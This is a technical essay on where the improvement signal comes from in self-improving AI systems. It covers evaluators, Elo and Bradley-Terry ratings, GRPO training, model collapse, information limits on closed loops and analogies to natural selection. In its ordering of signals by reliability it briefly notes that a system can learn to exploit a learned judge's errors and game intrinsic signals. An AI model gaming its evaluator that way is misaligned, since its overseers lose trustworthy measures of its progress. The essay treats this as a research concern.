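# Where the improvement signal comes from in self-improving systems

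## What an improvement signal is and where it can come from

A self-improving system takes part in producing a better version of itself or of its own outputs. Examples include a language model that criticises and rewrites its own draft, a game-playing program that trains against copies of itself, and an agent that edits its own code. All three run the same loop. The system proposes a change, an evaluator assesses it, and the system keeps or reinforces the changes that come out well, then starts again from its new state. An evaluator is anything that gives a candidate a verdict or a score. The improvement signal is the information that decides which changes the system keeps or reinforces.

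Keeping and reinforcing are different operations. A program that searches for faster algorithms keeps a candidate by storing its code and deriving the next candidates from it. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that answers resembling the well-scored ones become more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, divides every such training method into a source of data, a reward function, and an algorithm that converts the reward into a coefficient. The coefficient sets how strongly and in which direction each answer moves the weights. The conversion deserves as much attention as the reward because an algorithm can discard part of what the evaluator measured.

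### Why "better" needs an evaluator

The best-known argument about self-improving machines takes for granted that somebody or something can recognise a better design. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. But a machine that produces ten candidate successors and cannot tell which is the most capable has no basis for choosing which to build.

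Judging designs is an intellectual activity, so Good's definition can fairly be read to imply that the machine would do it better than any person. But the definition compares the machine only with people. It does not establish that the machine can reliably judge a successor more capable than itself, which the explosion requires at every step.

Good (1962) had been more specific three years earlier, when he imagined teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Cost and size are only proxies for the intelligence Good cared about, but they can be measured, so the loop can use them as a signal. In 1965 he wrote only "better", with no measure of it. Later definitions often have the same gap. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, defines recursive self-improvement as improving one's own ability to make self-improvements,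 but doesn't say how to recognise an improvement.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines "better" as better according to some evaluator. If an agent rewrites a program so that it runs in half the time but uses twice the memory, the program is better according to an evaluator that measures time and worse according to one that measures memory. The survey calls an evaluator a verifier if it guarantees that what it accepts is correct, as a proof checker does, and a judge if it offers no such guarantee, like a language model prompted to grade essays. Many papers use "verifier" more loosely, for any program that marks answers right or wrong. For example, a program that compares a final answer with the answer key guarantees that the two match, but it also accepts a lucky guess based on bad reasoning.

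### Form and origin

Improvement signals differ in form and origin. A relative signal ranks candidates against each other without showing how good any of them is, while an absolute signal scores each candidate on a fixed scale, regardless of the others. An internal signal uses a standard that comes from the improving system itself, while an external signal uses one that the system's own outputs do not determine. Form and origin are independent, so there are four combinations.

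| | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| **Relative** | A model picks the better of its own two answers | People pick the better of two answers |
| **Absolute** | A model scores its own answer from 1 to 10 | A clock measures a program's running time |

Whether a signal is a score or a comparison doesn't determine whether it is independent of the model being trained. The confusion usually comes from assuming that scores are measurements and comparisons are only opinions. When a model rates its own answer 7 out of 10, the score is absolute in form but depends on the same weights that produced the answer. Training that changes those weights may also change what earns a 7. People who choose between two answers give no absolute score, but retraining the model does not change their preferences. An external signal can still be wrong or incomplete, since people misjudge answers and a clock measures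 only speed.

The signal's origin is also separate from whether people take part in the loop, because a fully automated loop can have an entirely external signal. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) call a process self-improvement if it runs without ongoing human annotation or correction, and they explicitly allow outside components such as teacher models, verifiers and reward models.

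Some signals are partly internal and partly external. In self-play, the system supplies its own opponent, but the external rules of the game determine who wins. A reward model is a network that learns to predict human preferences, so it brings a copy of an external standard into the loop, and that copy may be inaccurate.

An improvement signal can change form as it passes through the loop. Absolute scores can be sorted into a ranking, but recovering absolute levels from a ranking requires information that the ranking does not contain. The standard mathematics of pairwise comparison shows what is missing.

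### Ratings from comparisons

The usual way to turn pairwise results into ratings is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo described it in 1928 for chess, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and the Elo ratings of chess players are a close relative, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Each competitor has a positive strength π, and the chance that A beats B is

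P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B).

If λ stands for the logarithm of π, the same statement becomes

log [P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)] = λ_A − λ_B.

The predicted chance of winning depends only on the difference between the players' ratings. On the usual Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, a lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of winning, whether the players are rated 1,000 and 1,200 or 2,400 and 2,600. Adding the same amount to every rating changes no prediction, so no number of game results can determine the overall level of the ratings. Statisticians say the model does not identify this level, and they set it by convention. For instance, *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) sets one team's skill to zero and measures the rest from there.

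After each game, the Elo rule changes a player's rating by a constant K times the difference between the actual result and the expected one. If both players have the same K, the winner gains as many points as the loser loses, so the average rating of a closed pool stays the same even if every player becomes much stronger or weaker. To see a trend, an engineer has to keep a fixed reference in the pool, such as a frozen early version of the program. Even then, the rating only shows how far newer versions have moved from that reference, measured in winning odds.

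The model also assumes that a single scale can explain all the results. Results are intransitive when A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C, as in rock-paper-scissors. Bradley-Terry cannot represent them, because λ_A > λ_B and λ_B > λ_C together imply λ_A > λ_C. The model even requires odds to multiply. In 1955 the same I. J. Good derived it from this rule, and Hamilton and colleagues reproduce his derivation. If A beats B at odds of two to one and B beats C at three to one, A must beat C at six to one. Odds of three to one between A and C would not fit, even though the results would be transitive.

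An Elo system gives no warning when its assumption fails. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that exactly one set of ratings still has an expected change of zero, so the ratings can settle. It also proves that these ratings depend on who plays whom. A small calculation shows how large the resulting error can be. If three players always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, and rock meets scissors ten times as often as either meets paper, the best-fitting ratings put rock about 215 points above paper. That implies a 78% chance that rock beats paper, although rock loses every game against paper.

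How much this matters in practice depends on the game. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites a 2018 analysis of about 200 computer chess programs in which Bradley-Terry, a model Zermelo devised for chess, fitted the results poorly. A poor fit does not by itself prove that the programs formed cycles, since a departure from the multiplication rule is enough to cause one. The danger for a self-improving system is that a second version can beat the first, and a third can beat the second, without the third being any better than the first.

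### Group-relative training of language models

Comparisons also govern much of the current training of language models, often without attracting notice, because the evaluator itself may supply absolute scores. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, is the main example. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network of similar size to predict how much reward to expect and reinforces the answers that exceed the prediction. GRPO saves the cost of that network by using the other answers as the benchmark. For each question it proceeds as follows:

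1. The model generates a group of answers. The DeepSeekMath experiments used 64 per question.
2. The evaluator gives each answer a reward r.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. The update makes every token (a word or piece of a word) of an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every token of an answer with a negative advantage less likely. Further terms limit how far one update can move the model.

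Suppose three answers to a question receive rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.082, so the advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Rewards of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give the same advantages, so the training signal is identical for a poor group and a good one. Rewards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 also give these advantages, because subtracting the mean removes the level of the rewards and dividing by the standard deviation removes their spread. Bradley-Terry ratings, by contrast, preserve the size of the gaps between answers.

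*DeepSeekMath* justifies comparing answers within a group by noting that reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the answer also makes the update less noisy without changing its expected direction, a standard result that Bay and Yearick (2026) recall in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. A relative signal can therefore raise an absolute quantity. For example, if a checker marks answers to mathematics problems, pushing towards the better answers in each group increases the share of correct answers, even though the update does not record that share.

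Dividing by the standard deviation is more contentious. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, explains that the standard deviation is small for questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, so dividing by it enlarges their advantages. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division to remove this bias. But the textbook notes that this gives less weight to questions that only a few of the answers get right, which may be the ones the model can learn the most from.

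When every answer in a group is right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens when every answer is wrong. These are opposite situations, and the checker distinguishes them perfectly well, but the update receives nothing in either case. For right-or-wrong rewards Bay and Yearick prove an exact formula. If k of G answers are correct, the size of the update is proportional to

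√(k(G − k)) / G,

multiplied by a term that contrasts the correct answers with the incorrect ones. With eight answers the factor is 0.5 for an even split, about 0.33 when a single answer is correct, and zero at both ends. If the model solves a question with probability p, the chance that the whole group agrees is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight this is under 1% at p = 0.5 and about 66% at p = 0.95.

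These silent groups are common. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of silent groups at 44% for groups of eight. The share also tends to grow during training. *PAPO* (2026) reports a rise from about 40% to 69% in one run on a seven-billion-parameter model, as accuracy levelled off. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of questions that still produced a signal fell below 40% late in training. Neither result shows that the loss of signal caused the plateau, since a model near the limit of its ability would show both. The mechanism does mean that a fixed set of questions provides less signal as the model comes to answer more of them correctly on every attempt.

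Researchers have tried several remedies. *DAPO* (2025) keeps sampling questions and discards those whose answers are all correct or all wrong until the batch is full, and reports reaching the same performance faster. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) tests the cruder approach of adding artificial failures to an all-correct group so that the advantages are no longer zero. Every version did worse than ordinary GRPO, because all the correct answers receive the same positive advantage. The added failures restore the size of the signal but don't distinguish better correct answers from worse ones.

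Niu and colleagues add real information instead, by training a model to rank the answers within a group. They compared a version that uses only the ranks with one that keeps the right-or-wrong score and adds a limited bonus for rank. On mathematical and logical problems, the version with only ranks did slightly worse, which they attribute to ranks not showing whether an answer is correct. They also had to limit the penalties for correct answers, because a correct answer in a strong group can rank near the bottom and receive a negative advantage. Training would then push the model away from that answer.

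### An ordering by reliability

The mathematics above concerns form. For origin there is no comparable formula, but Chen and colleagues propose an ordering of signals in four rungs:

- **Formal verifiers**, such as proof checkers and type systems, are sound by construction. A loop can run against them indefinitely without accepting a false improvement.
- **Execution feedback** comes from tests, compilers and benchmarks. It is reliable but incomplete, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong.
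- **Learned judges** include reward models and language models that grade answers. Their own competence limits them, and a system under training can learn to exploit their errors.
- **Intrinsic signals** are quantities such as a model's confidence in an answer or the agreement among its answers. They are the cheapest to obtain and the easiest to game.

From the top rung to the bottom, signals become less reliable but cover a wider range of tasks. A proof checker cannot evaluate a short story, whereas a model can report its confidence about anything. The rungs are ordered more by where a signal comes from than by its form, so a proof checker's verdicts stay on the top rung even after GRPO converts them into comparisons. The top two rungs are external and the bottom rung is internal. Learned judges can be either, depending on whether their standard comes from people or from the system being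 trained.

Chen and colleagues observe that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows the order of the rungs, which they call a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Their caution is warranted because their collection is a sample, 74% of it dates from 2026, and a single annotator checked the classification. It also includes work inside the leading AI companies only where the companies have published it. Researchers can demonstrate an improvement convincingly only where they can measure it well, which is largely on tasks that have proof checkers and tests. Some of the pattern may therefore reflect where gains are easy to show. The ordering also ranks signals only by how well they indicate progress towards a goal that has already been chosen.

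## What a loop can gain without outside information

In a closed loop, the candidates, the training data and the evaluator all come from the same system. The simplest example is a language model trained on its predecessor's outputs. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) analyses this loop mathematically. A claim in an early version went further than the mathematics supports, and the September 2026 version corrects it.

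### Imitation has no direction

Let Q_t stand for the model at step t, treated as a probability distribution over outputs. A language model normally learns by making its training data as probable as possible. If the data are a very large sample of Q_t's outputs, the successor Q minimises the cross-entropy

H(Q_t, Q) = H(Q_t) + D(Q_t ‖ Q).

The first term is the entropy of the old model, which the successor cannot affect. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q departs from Q_t. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best successor is therefore an exact copy of the old model. If training starts from such a copy, the expected update is zero, and any change to the model comes from sampling noise.

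If a model answers a question correctly in 60% of its attempts, a successor that learns from all those attempts will also be right 60% of the time. Extra computation only makes the successor match the original model more closely.

Filtering a model's outputs before training on them can improve its successor. Zenil writes w(x) for the weight that a filter gives to output x, and the best successor is the old distribution reweighted by w. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a filter keeps 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the filter keeps 54 correct answers and 12 wrong ones, so the successor is right about 82% of the time. A filter that keeps half of the attempts at random leaves accuracy at 60%. The training objective is the same in both cases and does not determine w, so the whole gain comes from the filter's ability to distinguish right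 answers from wrong ones. A model can sometimes be its own filter, because recognising a good answer can be easier than producing one.

### Diversity lost in resampling

The copy is exact only if the sample is unlimited. Suppose instead that the successor learns from N outputs and reproduces their frequencies. Diversity, D, can be defined as the chance that two outputs drawn at random from the model differ. Two draws from the successor come from the same training example with probability 1/N, in which case they are identical. Otherwise they come from two independent draws from the old model, which differ with probability D_t. On average, then,

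D_{t+1} = (1 − 1/N) D_t.

Each generation of N outputs removes a fraction 1/N of the remaining diversity. With N = 100, about 37% of the diversity (0.99^100) is left after 100 generations. With N = 1,000,000, 100 generations remove about 0.01%.

Rare outputs disappear first. An output that the model produces 1% of the time has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and if it is absent, a successor that copies the sample's frequencies can never produce it again. This drift does not favour good outputs over bad ones, because the expected share of each output stays the same across generations. The loop eventually settles on a single output, and if 60% of the initial outputs were correct, that output has a 60% chance of being correct.

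The 1/N rule assumes that the successor memorises its sample. A neural network that generalises can give some probability to outputs that were not in its sample, so the rule is a benchmark for real models, not an exact prediction.

### How much outside data is enough

Outside data can pull the loop back towards the truth. Let a_t be the share of the training data at step t that comes from the true distribution P, with the rest coming from the current model. If the sample is unlimited and the model can fit any distribution, the successor matches the mixture:

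Q_{t+1} = a_t P + (1 − a_t) Q_t.

Subtracting P from both sides gives

Q_{t+1} − P = (1 − a_t)(Q_t − P).

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − a_t, where a_t is the outside share at step t. After T steps, the fraction of the original error left is (1 − a_0)(1 − a_1)…(1 − a_{T−1}). With a constant outside share of 10%, this fraction falls below 1% in 44 steps.

The error can still converge to zero if the outside share shrinks towards zero, provided the share shrinks slowly enough. With a_t = 1/(t+2), the error is multiplied by 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on. These factors cancel to leave 1/(T+1) of the original error after T steps, which is 1% after 99 steps and tends to zero. With a_t = 1/(t+2)², the remaining fraction is (T+2)/(2(T+1)), so at least half of the original error always remains. For shares below one, the error tends to zero exactly when the shares add up to infinity. The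 sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, whereas 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds about 0.645.

Degeneration is not inevitable when the outside share tends to zero, because a pull towards the truth that weakens at every step can still be unlimited in total, as the first schedule shows. Zenil claimed otherwise in an earlier version of the paper, reasoning that the pull disappears in the limit and leaves the model's average to wander at random. The September version corrects this. Chen and colleagues still repeat the earlier claim in their July 2026 survey, and so overstate the proportion of outside data a loop needs.

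When samples are finite, Zenil adds a second condition, that N_t a_t must grow without limit, where N_t is the size of the training set at step t and a_t is the share of it that comes from outside. This product is the number of outside examples at step t, so the outside share can shrink toward zero only if the number of outside examples keeps growing. The condition is needed because sampling adds error variance in proportion to 1/N_t, while the outside data remove a fraction of roughly 2a_t of the variance already present. The two effects balance when the variance is proportional to 1/(N_t a_t). Under the schedule a_t = 1/(t+2), the training set has to grow faster than the number of steps.

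Imperfect training adds a further limit. If every step introduces an error of size δ, and the outside share is a constant a, Zenil's bound on the total error settles at δ/a. That is ten times the error of a single step when a is 10%, and a hundred times when a is 1%. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a case in which 10% fresh data was too little. Diffusion models, which generate data by learning to remove noise, were repeatedly retrained on a mixture of fresh and synthetic samples, and their output distribution kept spreading as errors accumulated.

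### Model collapse and the choice of update rule

Model collapse is the decline of generative models as successive generations train on more and more synthetic data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three errors that build up over these generations. They come from finite samples, a model family that cannot represent the true distribution, and imperfect training.

Two papers from 2024 appear to disagree about whether collapse is avoidable, but they studied different training setups. Shumailov and colleagues, in *Nature*, studied replacement, in which each generation trains only on the outputs of the one before. They found that models first lost the rare parts of the distribution and then degenerated. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied accumulation, in which each new synthetic batch is added to the original real data, and found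 that the error stayed bounded.

Both results can be true because their update rules differ, as estimating an average shows. Suppose the first generation estimates an average from n real measurements with variance σ². Its expected squared error is σ²/n. Under replacement, each later generation estimates the average from n synthetic measurements drawn from the previous generation's fitted model. If the fitted variance stays correct on average, each synthetic generation adds another σ²/n, so after 99 of them the expected squared error is 100 times its initial value.

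Under accumulation, the batch at generation k makes up only 1/k of the pool, so it adds σ²/(nk²) to the error. The total error is σ²/n times 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, a sum that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After the same 99 synthetic generations, the error is about 1.63 times its initial value.

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proves that, for Gaussian (bell-curve) data in any number of dimensions, the squared error of the estimated mean stays between one and two times its initial value if no new real data arrive. In the paper's simulation, which started from 20 real examples and added 10 synthetic ones per round, the error rose by 74% and levelled off. Accumulating data therefore keeps the error from growing without limit, but the loop never does better than its first fit.

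Turgeman and Tirer study batches that mix new real examples with synthetic ones when the learner cannot tell them apart. For each batch, they multiply the real share by the batch's share of the whole pool, then add up these products over all rounds. Their main result is that the estimates converge to the truth if and only if this sum is infinite. Any constant real share, however small, satisfies the condition.

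| Data for the next generation | Squared error of the estimated mean |
|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only | Grows without limit |
| All data so far, with no new real data | Rises to at most twice its initial value |
| All data so far, with a constant real share in each new batch | Falls to zero |
| All data so far, with a real share of about 1/ln t in each new batch | Falls to zero |
| All data so far, with a real share of 1/√t or 1/t in each new batch | Stays above zero |

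The last row seems to contradict Zenil's schedule, in which an outside share of about 1/t is enough. The difference again comes from the update rule. In Zenil's loop, each successor fits only the current mixture, so the outside data have their full weight of a_t. In an accumulating pool with equal batches, the newest batch has a weight of only about 1/t, so a real share of about 1/t within that batch has a weight of about 1/t² in the pool. Old data reduce the effect of new noise, but old synthetic data also preserve past errors and slow their correction.

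Convergence can also be too slow to matter. When more than half of each new batch is real, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/N as the pool of N examples grows, the same rate as with purely real data. When the real share a is below half, the error falls only as N^(−2a). Halving the error then takes 32 times as much data if 10% of each batch is real, and about 10^15 times as much if 1% is. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also analyses the Gaussian case and concludes that even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. By Turgeman and Tirer's rates, that change would take more data than anyone could collect. Turgeman and Tirer also calculate that removing every synthetic example from a pool of a million, of which 90% to 95% are synthetic, would give the accuracy of about a thousand times as many real examples.

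Turgeman and Tirer also trained diffusion models repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Whenever new batches included some real images, the quality score stayed better than its initial value. Without real images, the score never improved, but it remained bounded. When synthetic images dominated, the improvement eventually stopped, which the Gaussian theory does not predict. They suggest that their simple training method and small model may be responsible. This is plausible because a Gaussian model can represent Gaussian data exactly, so their theory covers only the error from finite samples.

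Accumulation is not guaranteed to prevent collapse in every model either. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), citing a 2025 analysis by Barzilai and Shamir, notes that it does so only under certain regularity conditions. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a study in which error levelled off even though each generation trained on only a sample of the accumulated pool, but it also cites an argument that accumulation merely delays collapse. In the Gaussian case, the bound holds for any number of generations, so accumulation does more than delay collapse. No equally general proof exists for large neural networks.

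A more pessimistic reading of the evidence uses "collapse" in another sense, to mean that a larger training set no longer improves performance. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites work by Dohmatob and colleagues for the claim that even a tiny fraction of synthetic data can trigger this kind of collapse. This happens whenever the synthetic data contain a fixed error. If 1% of a dataset comes from a source whose average is wrong by b, the fitted average is wrong by 0.01b however large the dataset is. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, by contrast, the synthetic data come from the current model, so their error shrinks as the model improves.

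The work of 2025 and 2026 has settled much of the dispute for simple models. Pure replacement degrades them, accumulation limits the damage, and further improvement in the fit requires new real data. Chen and colleagues list the minimum amount of outside information needed in practice as an open problem, and the Gaussian formulas do not give that amount for a language model. The theory covers only loops meant to reproduce a distribution, with no evaluator to select better outputs, so it does not by itself limit loops that have one.

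### What computation can add

A more general argument against closed loops comes from information theory. Suppose some fact about the world, M, influences a dataset X, and a program computes Y from X alone. The data-processing inequality states that

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one variable reveals about another. In a closed loop, the world shapes the original data, the data shape the first model, and that model's outputs shape the next. No step in this chain can increase the total information about the world. The same holds for a group of models that train on each other's outputs. One member can learn something that another already knew, but the group as a whole gains no information from outside.

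The reply, which the September version of Zenil's paper accepts, is that the inequality counts information whether or not anyone can use it. Zenil's example is a search through n positions for a single 1. The full string already determines where the 1 is, so finding it adds no information in the technical sense. But a program that inspects q positions and then names one is right with probability (q + 1)/n. With 1,000 positions, it succeeds 10% of the time after 99 inspections and always after 999, although the string has not changed. In the same way, the rules of chess determine which moves are best and a set of axioms determines which theorems follow, so a program that has the rules or a proof checker can improve a great deal without new data.

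Zenil tested how extra search affects the prediction of short binary sequences. The experiment listed 11,250 simple rules for generating sequences and used 48 of them as targets. Each method had to predict the next 64 bits of a target sequence from the first 16. Predictions improved as the search allowed longer descriptions of rules, even though the observed bits stayed the same. At the largest search budget, an average over all the listed rules that fitted the 16 bits predicted 74.8% of the later bits correctly. A small neural network trained on the same 16 bits predicted 54.4% correctly, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

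The result supports the reply, but the search used outside information, which came from the set of hypotheses instead of the data. The experimenter had written the list of possible rules, and it included the correct rule for every target. The neural network had no such list, and Zenil does not present the network as a stand-in for a leading language model.

The reply refutes the claim in Zenil's earlier version that a closed loop can never become more capable. It does not affect the self-imitation result, because that result concerns what the training objective rewards, not how much information the data contain. Computation also cannot recover information the loop has destroyed. If a rare fact has disappeared from the model's outputs and the original data are gone, further training on those outputs cannot restore it, except by a lucky guess that the loop cannot recognise as correct.

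Computation also cannot decide between explanations that fit all the available data equally well. Zenil gives the example of two physical systems that behave identically while someone observes them but diverge after a disturbance. Someone has to disturb the real system and observe the result to learn which of the two it is. A preference for simpler explanations can suggest an answer, as when the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 suggests that 10 comes next, but infinitely many other rules also produce those four numbers.

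Zhang and colleagues hypothesize instead that the barrier is a threshold, which a self-improving language model crosses only when it can simulate its own workings and use the result to choose modifications. They draw on the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below a critical complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build more complex ones. A model past the threshold would still need an improvement signal. Zhang and colleagues prove in their formal framework that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement.

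Zenil's second experiment measured what outside information adds to a loop. Three versions of a loop started from the same eight bits of each target sequence and added one bit in each of 14 cycles. In the closed version, the loop's current leading rule supplied the new bit. In the second, the experimenter revealed the true bit at a random unresolved position. The third version chose the position where the leading candidate rules' predictions differed most and received the true bit there.

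| Source of the new bit | Accuracy on the next 64 bits | Correct rule found |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's own current rule | 53.8% | 1 of 48 |
| True bit at a random position | 99.0% | 42 of 48 |
| True bit at the most disputed position | 100% | 48 of 48 |

All three versions remained consistent with the bits they had accepted, so a check of internal consistency could not have told the failing loop from the successful ones. The version that chose its own questions needed only about five true bits on average, partly because the list was short. It had only 11,250 candidates, and fourteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 16,384 possibilities. The outside source also never made a mistake, and it supplied new data instead of judging finished candidates, so the experiment shows how much a loop can gain from a few outside facts under very favourable conditions.

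## Natural selection, which compares rivals and has no target

Natural selection improves organisms without anyone deciding what counts as an improvement. Individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and the types that leave more surviving offspring become more common. Reproduction serves as the evaluation, and the score is a type's fitness, which in the simplest models is the average number of surviving offspring per individual.

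If type i makes up a share p_i of the population and has fitness w_i, its share in the next generation is

p_i′ = p_i × w_i / w̄,

where w̄ is the mean fitness of the whole population. A filter reweights a model's outputs in the same way, with the filter's weight in place of fitness. Multiplying every fitness by the same factor also multiplies w̄ by that factor, so the new shares stay the same.

Suppose a population starts with 50 individuals of each of two types. If the types grow by factors of 2 and 1 per generation, they number 100 and 50 after one generation, and the fitter type makes up two thirds of a population of 150. If the factors are 0.8 and 0.4, they number 40 and 20, so the fitter type again makes up two thirds, but of a population of 60. After a second generation, its share is 80% in both cases, while the populations number 250 and 40. If the growth factors stay the same, the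 second population dies out as the fitter type's share approaches 100%.

The equation also has no term for what the organisms are like. The Price equation extends it to any trait z. Selection changes the average of the trait by Cov(w, z)/w̄, so the average rises if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring, whatever the trait is. A second term covers differences between parents and offspring, such as mutations. Eyes, for example, evolved into very complex organs, but animals readily lose them after moving into dark caves (Greig and Ono, 2021, *Failure to progress*). Eyes use energy and bring no benefit there.

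### Fisher's theorem and its moving standard

In 1930 the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, and he compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. A simple version follows from the selection equation. If each type's fitness stays fixed, the new mean is the sum of p_i w_i²/w̄, and subtracting the old mean leaves

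change in mean fitness = Var(w) / w̄.

A variance is never negative, so the mean cannot fall. In the growing population above, the variance is 0.25 and the mean is 1.5, so the mean rises by a sixth of a point, to 1.67. In the shrinking population, it rises from 0.6 to 0.67. Both gains are one ninth of the starting mean.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) applies these equations to AI systems that design their successors and describes the limits of this result. Without mutation, mean fitness rises only to the highest fitness in the original population. New types can appear through mutation, but mean fitness is guaranteed to rise only if mutation rates are very low.

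Fisher's own theorem covers sexual reproduction, which breaks up combinations of genes. It therefore uses the additive genetic variance, the part of the variation in fitness predicted by adding up the average effects of individual genes. Many geneticists took the theorem to mean that a population's mean fitness always rises at a rate equal to this variance, and concluded that it held only under special conditions. Price (1972) argued in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear* that they had misread it.

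Price wrote mean fitness as M = Σ bQ, where Q is the frequency of a gene and b is its estimated effect on fitness. The part of the change in M due to selection is the change that would occur if the frequencies changed but the effects b kept their old values. The rest comes from changes in b, which Fisher attributed entirely to the environment, a term he used unusually broadly to include crowding, climate, other species and even the other genes in the population. Fisher's theorem states only that the part due to selection equals the additive genetic variance.

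On this reading, selection always improves a population's fit to the conditions that existed a moment earlier. The conditions then change, partly because of selection, and what counts as fitness changes with them. Price concluded that mean fitness is "about as likely to decrease under natural selection as to increase". He also pointed out that a species' growth rate has to stay near zero most of the time, because otherwise the species would die out or overrun the earth.

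Measuring fitness relative to the population mean makes the cancellation exact. Mean relative fitness is one in every generation by definition, and *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) shows that the environmental term must therefore equal minus the variance. In the population with growth factors of 2 and 1, the fitter type starts with a relative fitness of 2/1.5, or 1.33. One generation later it is 2/1.67, or 1.20. The type still doubles every generation, but it now makes up more of the population, which raises the mean.

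Fisher himself had written an equation for the total change, and Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection*, revived it:

dM/dt = W − D − M/C.

Here M is the population's growth rate, births minus deaths, so the population size is steady when M is zero. W is the additive genetic variance in fitness, D is the rate at which the environment deteriorates, and M/C represents crowding. If W and D stay constant, M settles at C(W − D). So if the environment worsens faster than selection can improve the species, M ends up negative and the population shrinks towards extinction.

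Grafen replaces the constants with a model in which the best value of some trait, such as body size, moves at a steady speed λ. The population follows this optimum but settles λτ/μ behind it, where τ is larger when selection is weaker and μ measures the supply of new mutations. At that distance, the gain from directional selection and the loss from the moving optimum both equal λ²/(μτ), so they cancel. A record of population size alone would therefore show no change, even though the average trait shifts every generation.

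Biologists still disagree about the value of Fisher's theorem. Grafen defends it as a mathematical form of Darwin's argument that selection improves organisms, because it isolates what selection contributes. Others, including Warren Ewens and Sabin Lessard, accept the mathematics but doubt that a partial change in mean fitness means anything biologically. Both sides agree that the theorem does not guarantee that mean fitness will rise overall.

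### Selection to extinction

Price's division also explains how selection can harm a population without any outside change. *The purpose of adaptation* describes a population in which each individual does better by behaving selfishly. Selfish individuals leave more offspring, which by itself raises average fitness. But their offspring make the social environment worse for everyone, so average fitness falls.

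Selection can lower a population's mean growth factor, as an invented example shows. Let s be the share of selfish individuals, and let the growth factor be 1.3 − 0.6s for selfish individuals and 1.2 − 0.6s for the others. Being selfish always adds 0.1 to an individual's growth factor. When half the population is selfish, the growth factors are 1.0 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.95. One generation later, the selfish share is 52.6%. If the growth factors had stayed the same, the mean would have risen by 0.0026, as Fisher's theorem predicts. But the larger selfish share lowers every growth factor by 0.0158, so the mean drops to about 0.937.

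In this example, a population with few selfish members grows by almost 20% per generation. The selfish share rises in every generation, and once it exceeds 40%, the population starts to shrink. When nearly everyone is selfish, the growth factor is 0.7, and after 39 generations at that rate a population of a million falls below one. Biologists call this outcome evolutionary suicide. Selfishness can spread without causing extinction, because falling numbers often leave more food and space for the survivors. If this raises growth factors enough, the population settles at a smaller size.

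### The Red Queen and the physical environment

Fisher expected that the evolution of other organisms would usually worsen a species' environment more than changes in climate would. In a passage quoted in *Host–parasite coevolution*, he inferred that some species would improve faster than their environment deteriorated and others more slowly, so the general level of adaptation would stay nearly constant.

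The American biologist Leigh Van Valen developed a similar idea in 1973 from the fossil record. He found that within a group of related organisms, a lineage's chance of extinction hardly depended on how long it had already survived. If lineages became steadily better at surviving, the older ones should die out less often. Van Valen proposed that each species' gain is a loss for its competitors, predators or parasites, so all of them have to keep evolving to hold their position. He named the hypothesis after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that it takes all the running she can do to stay in the same place.

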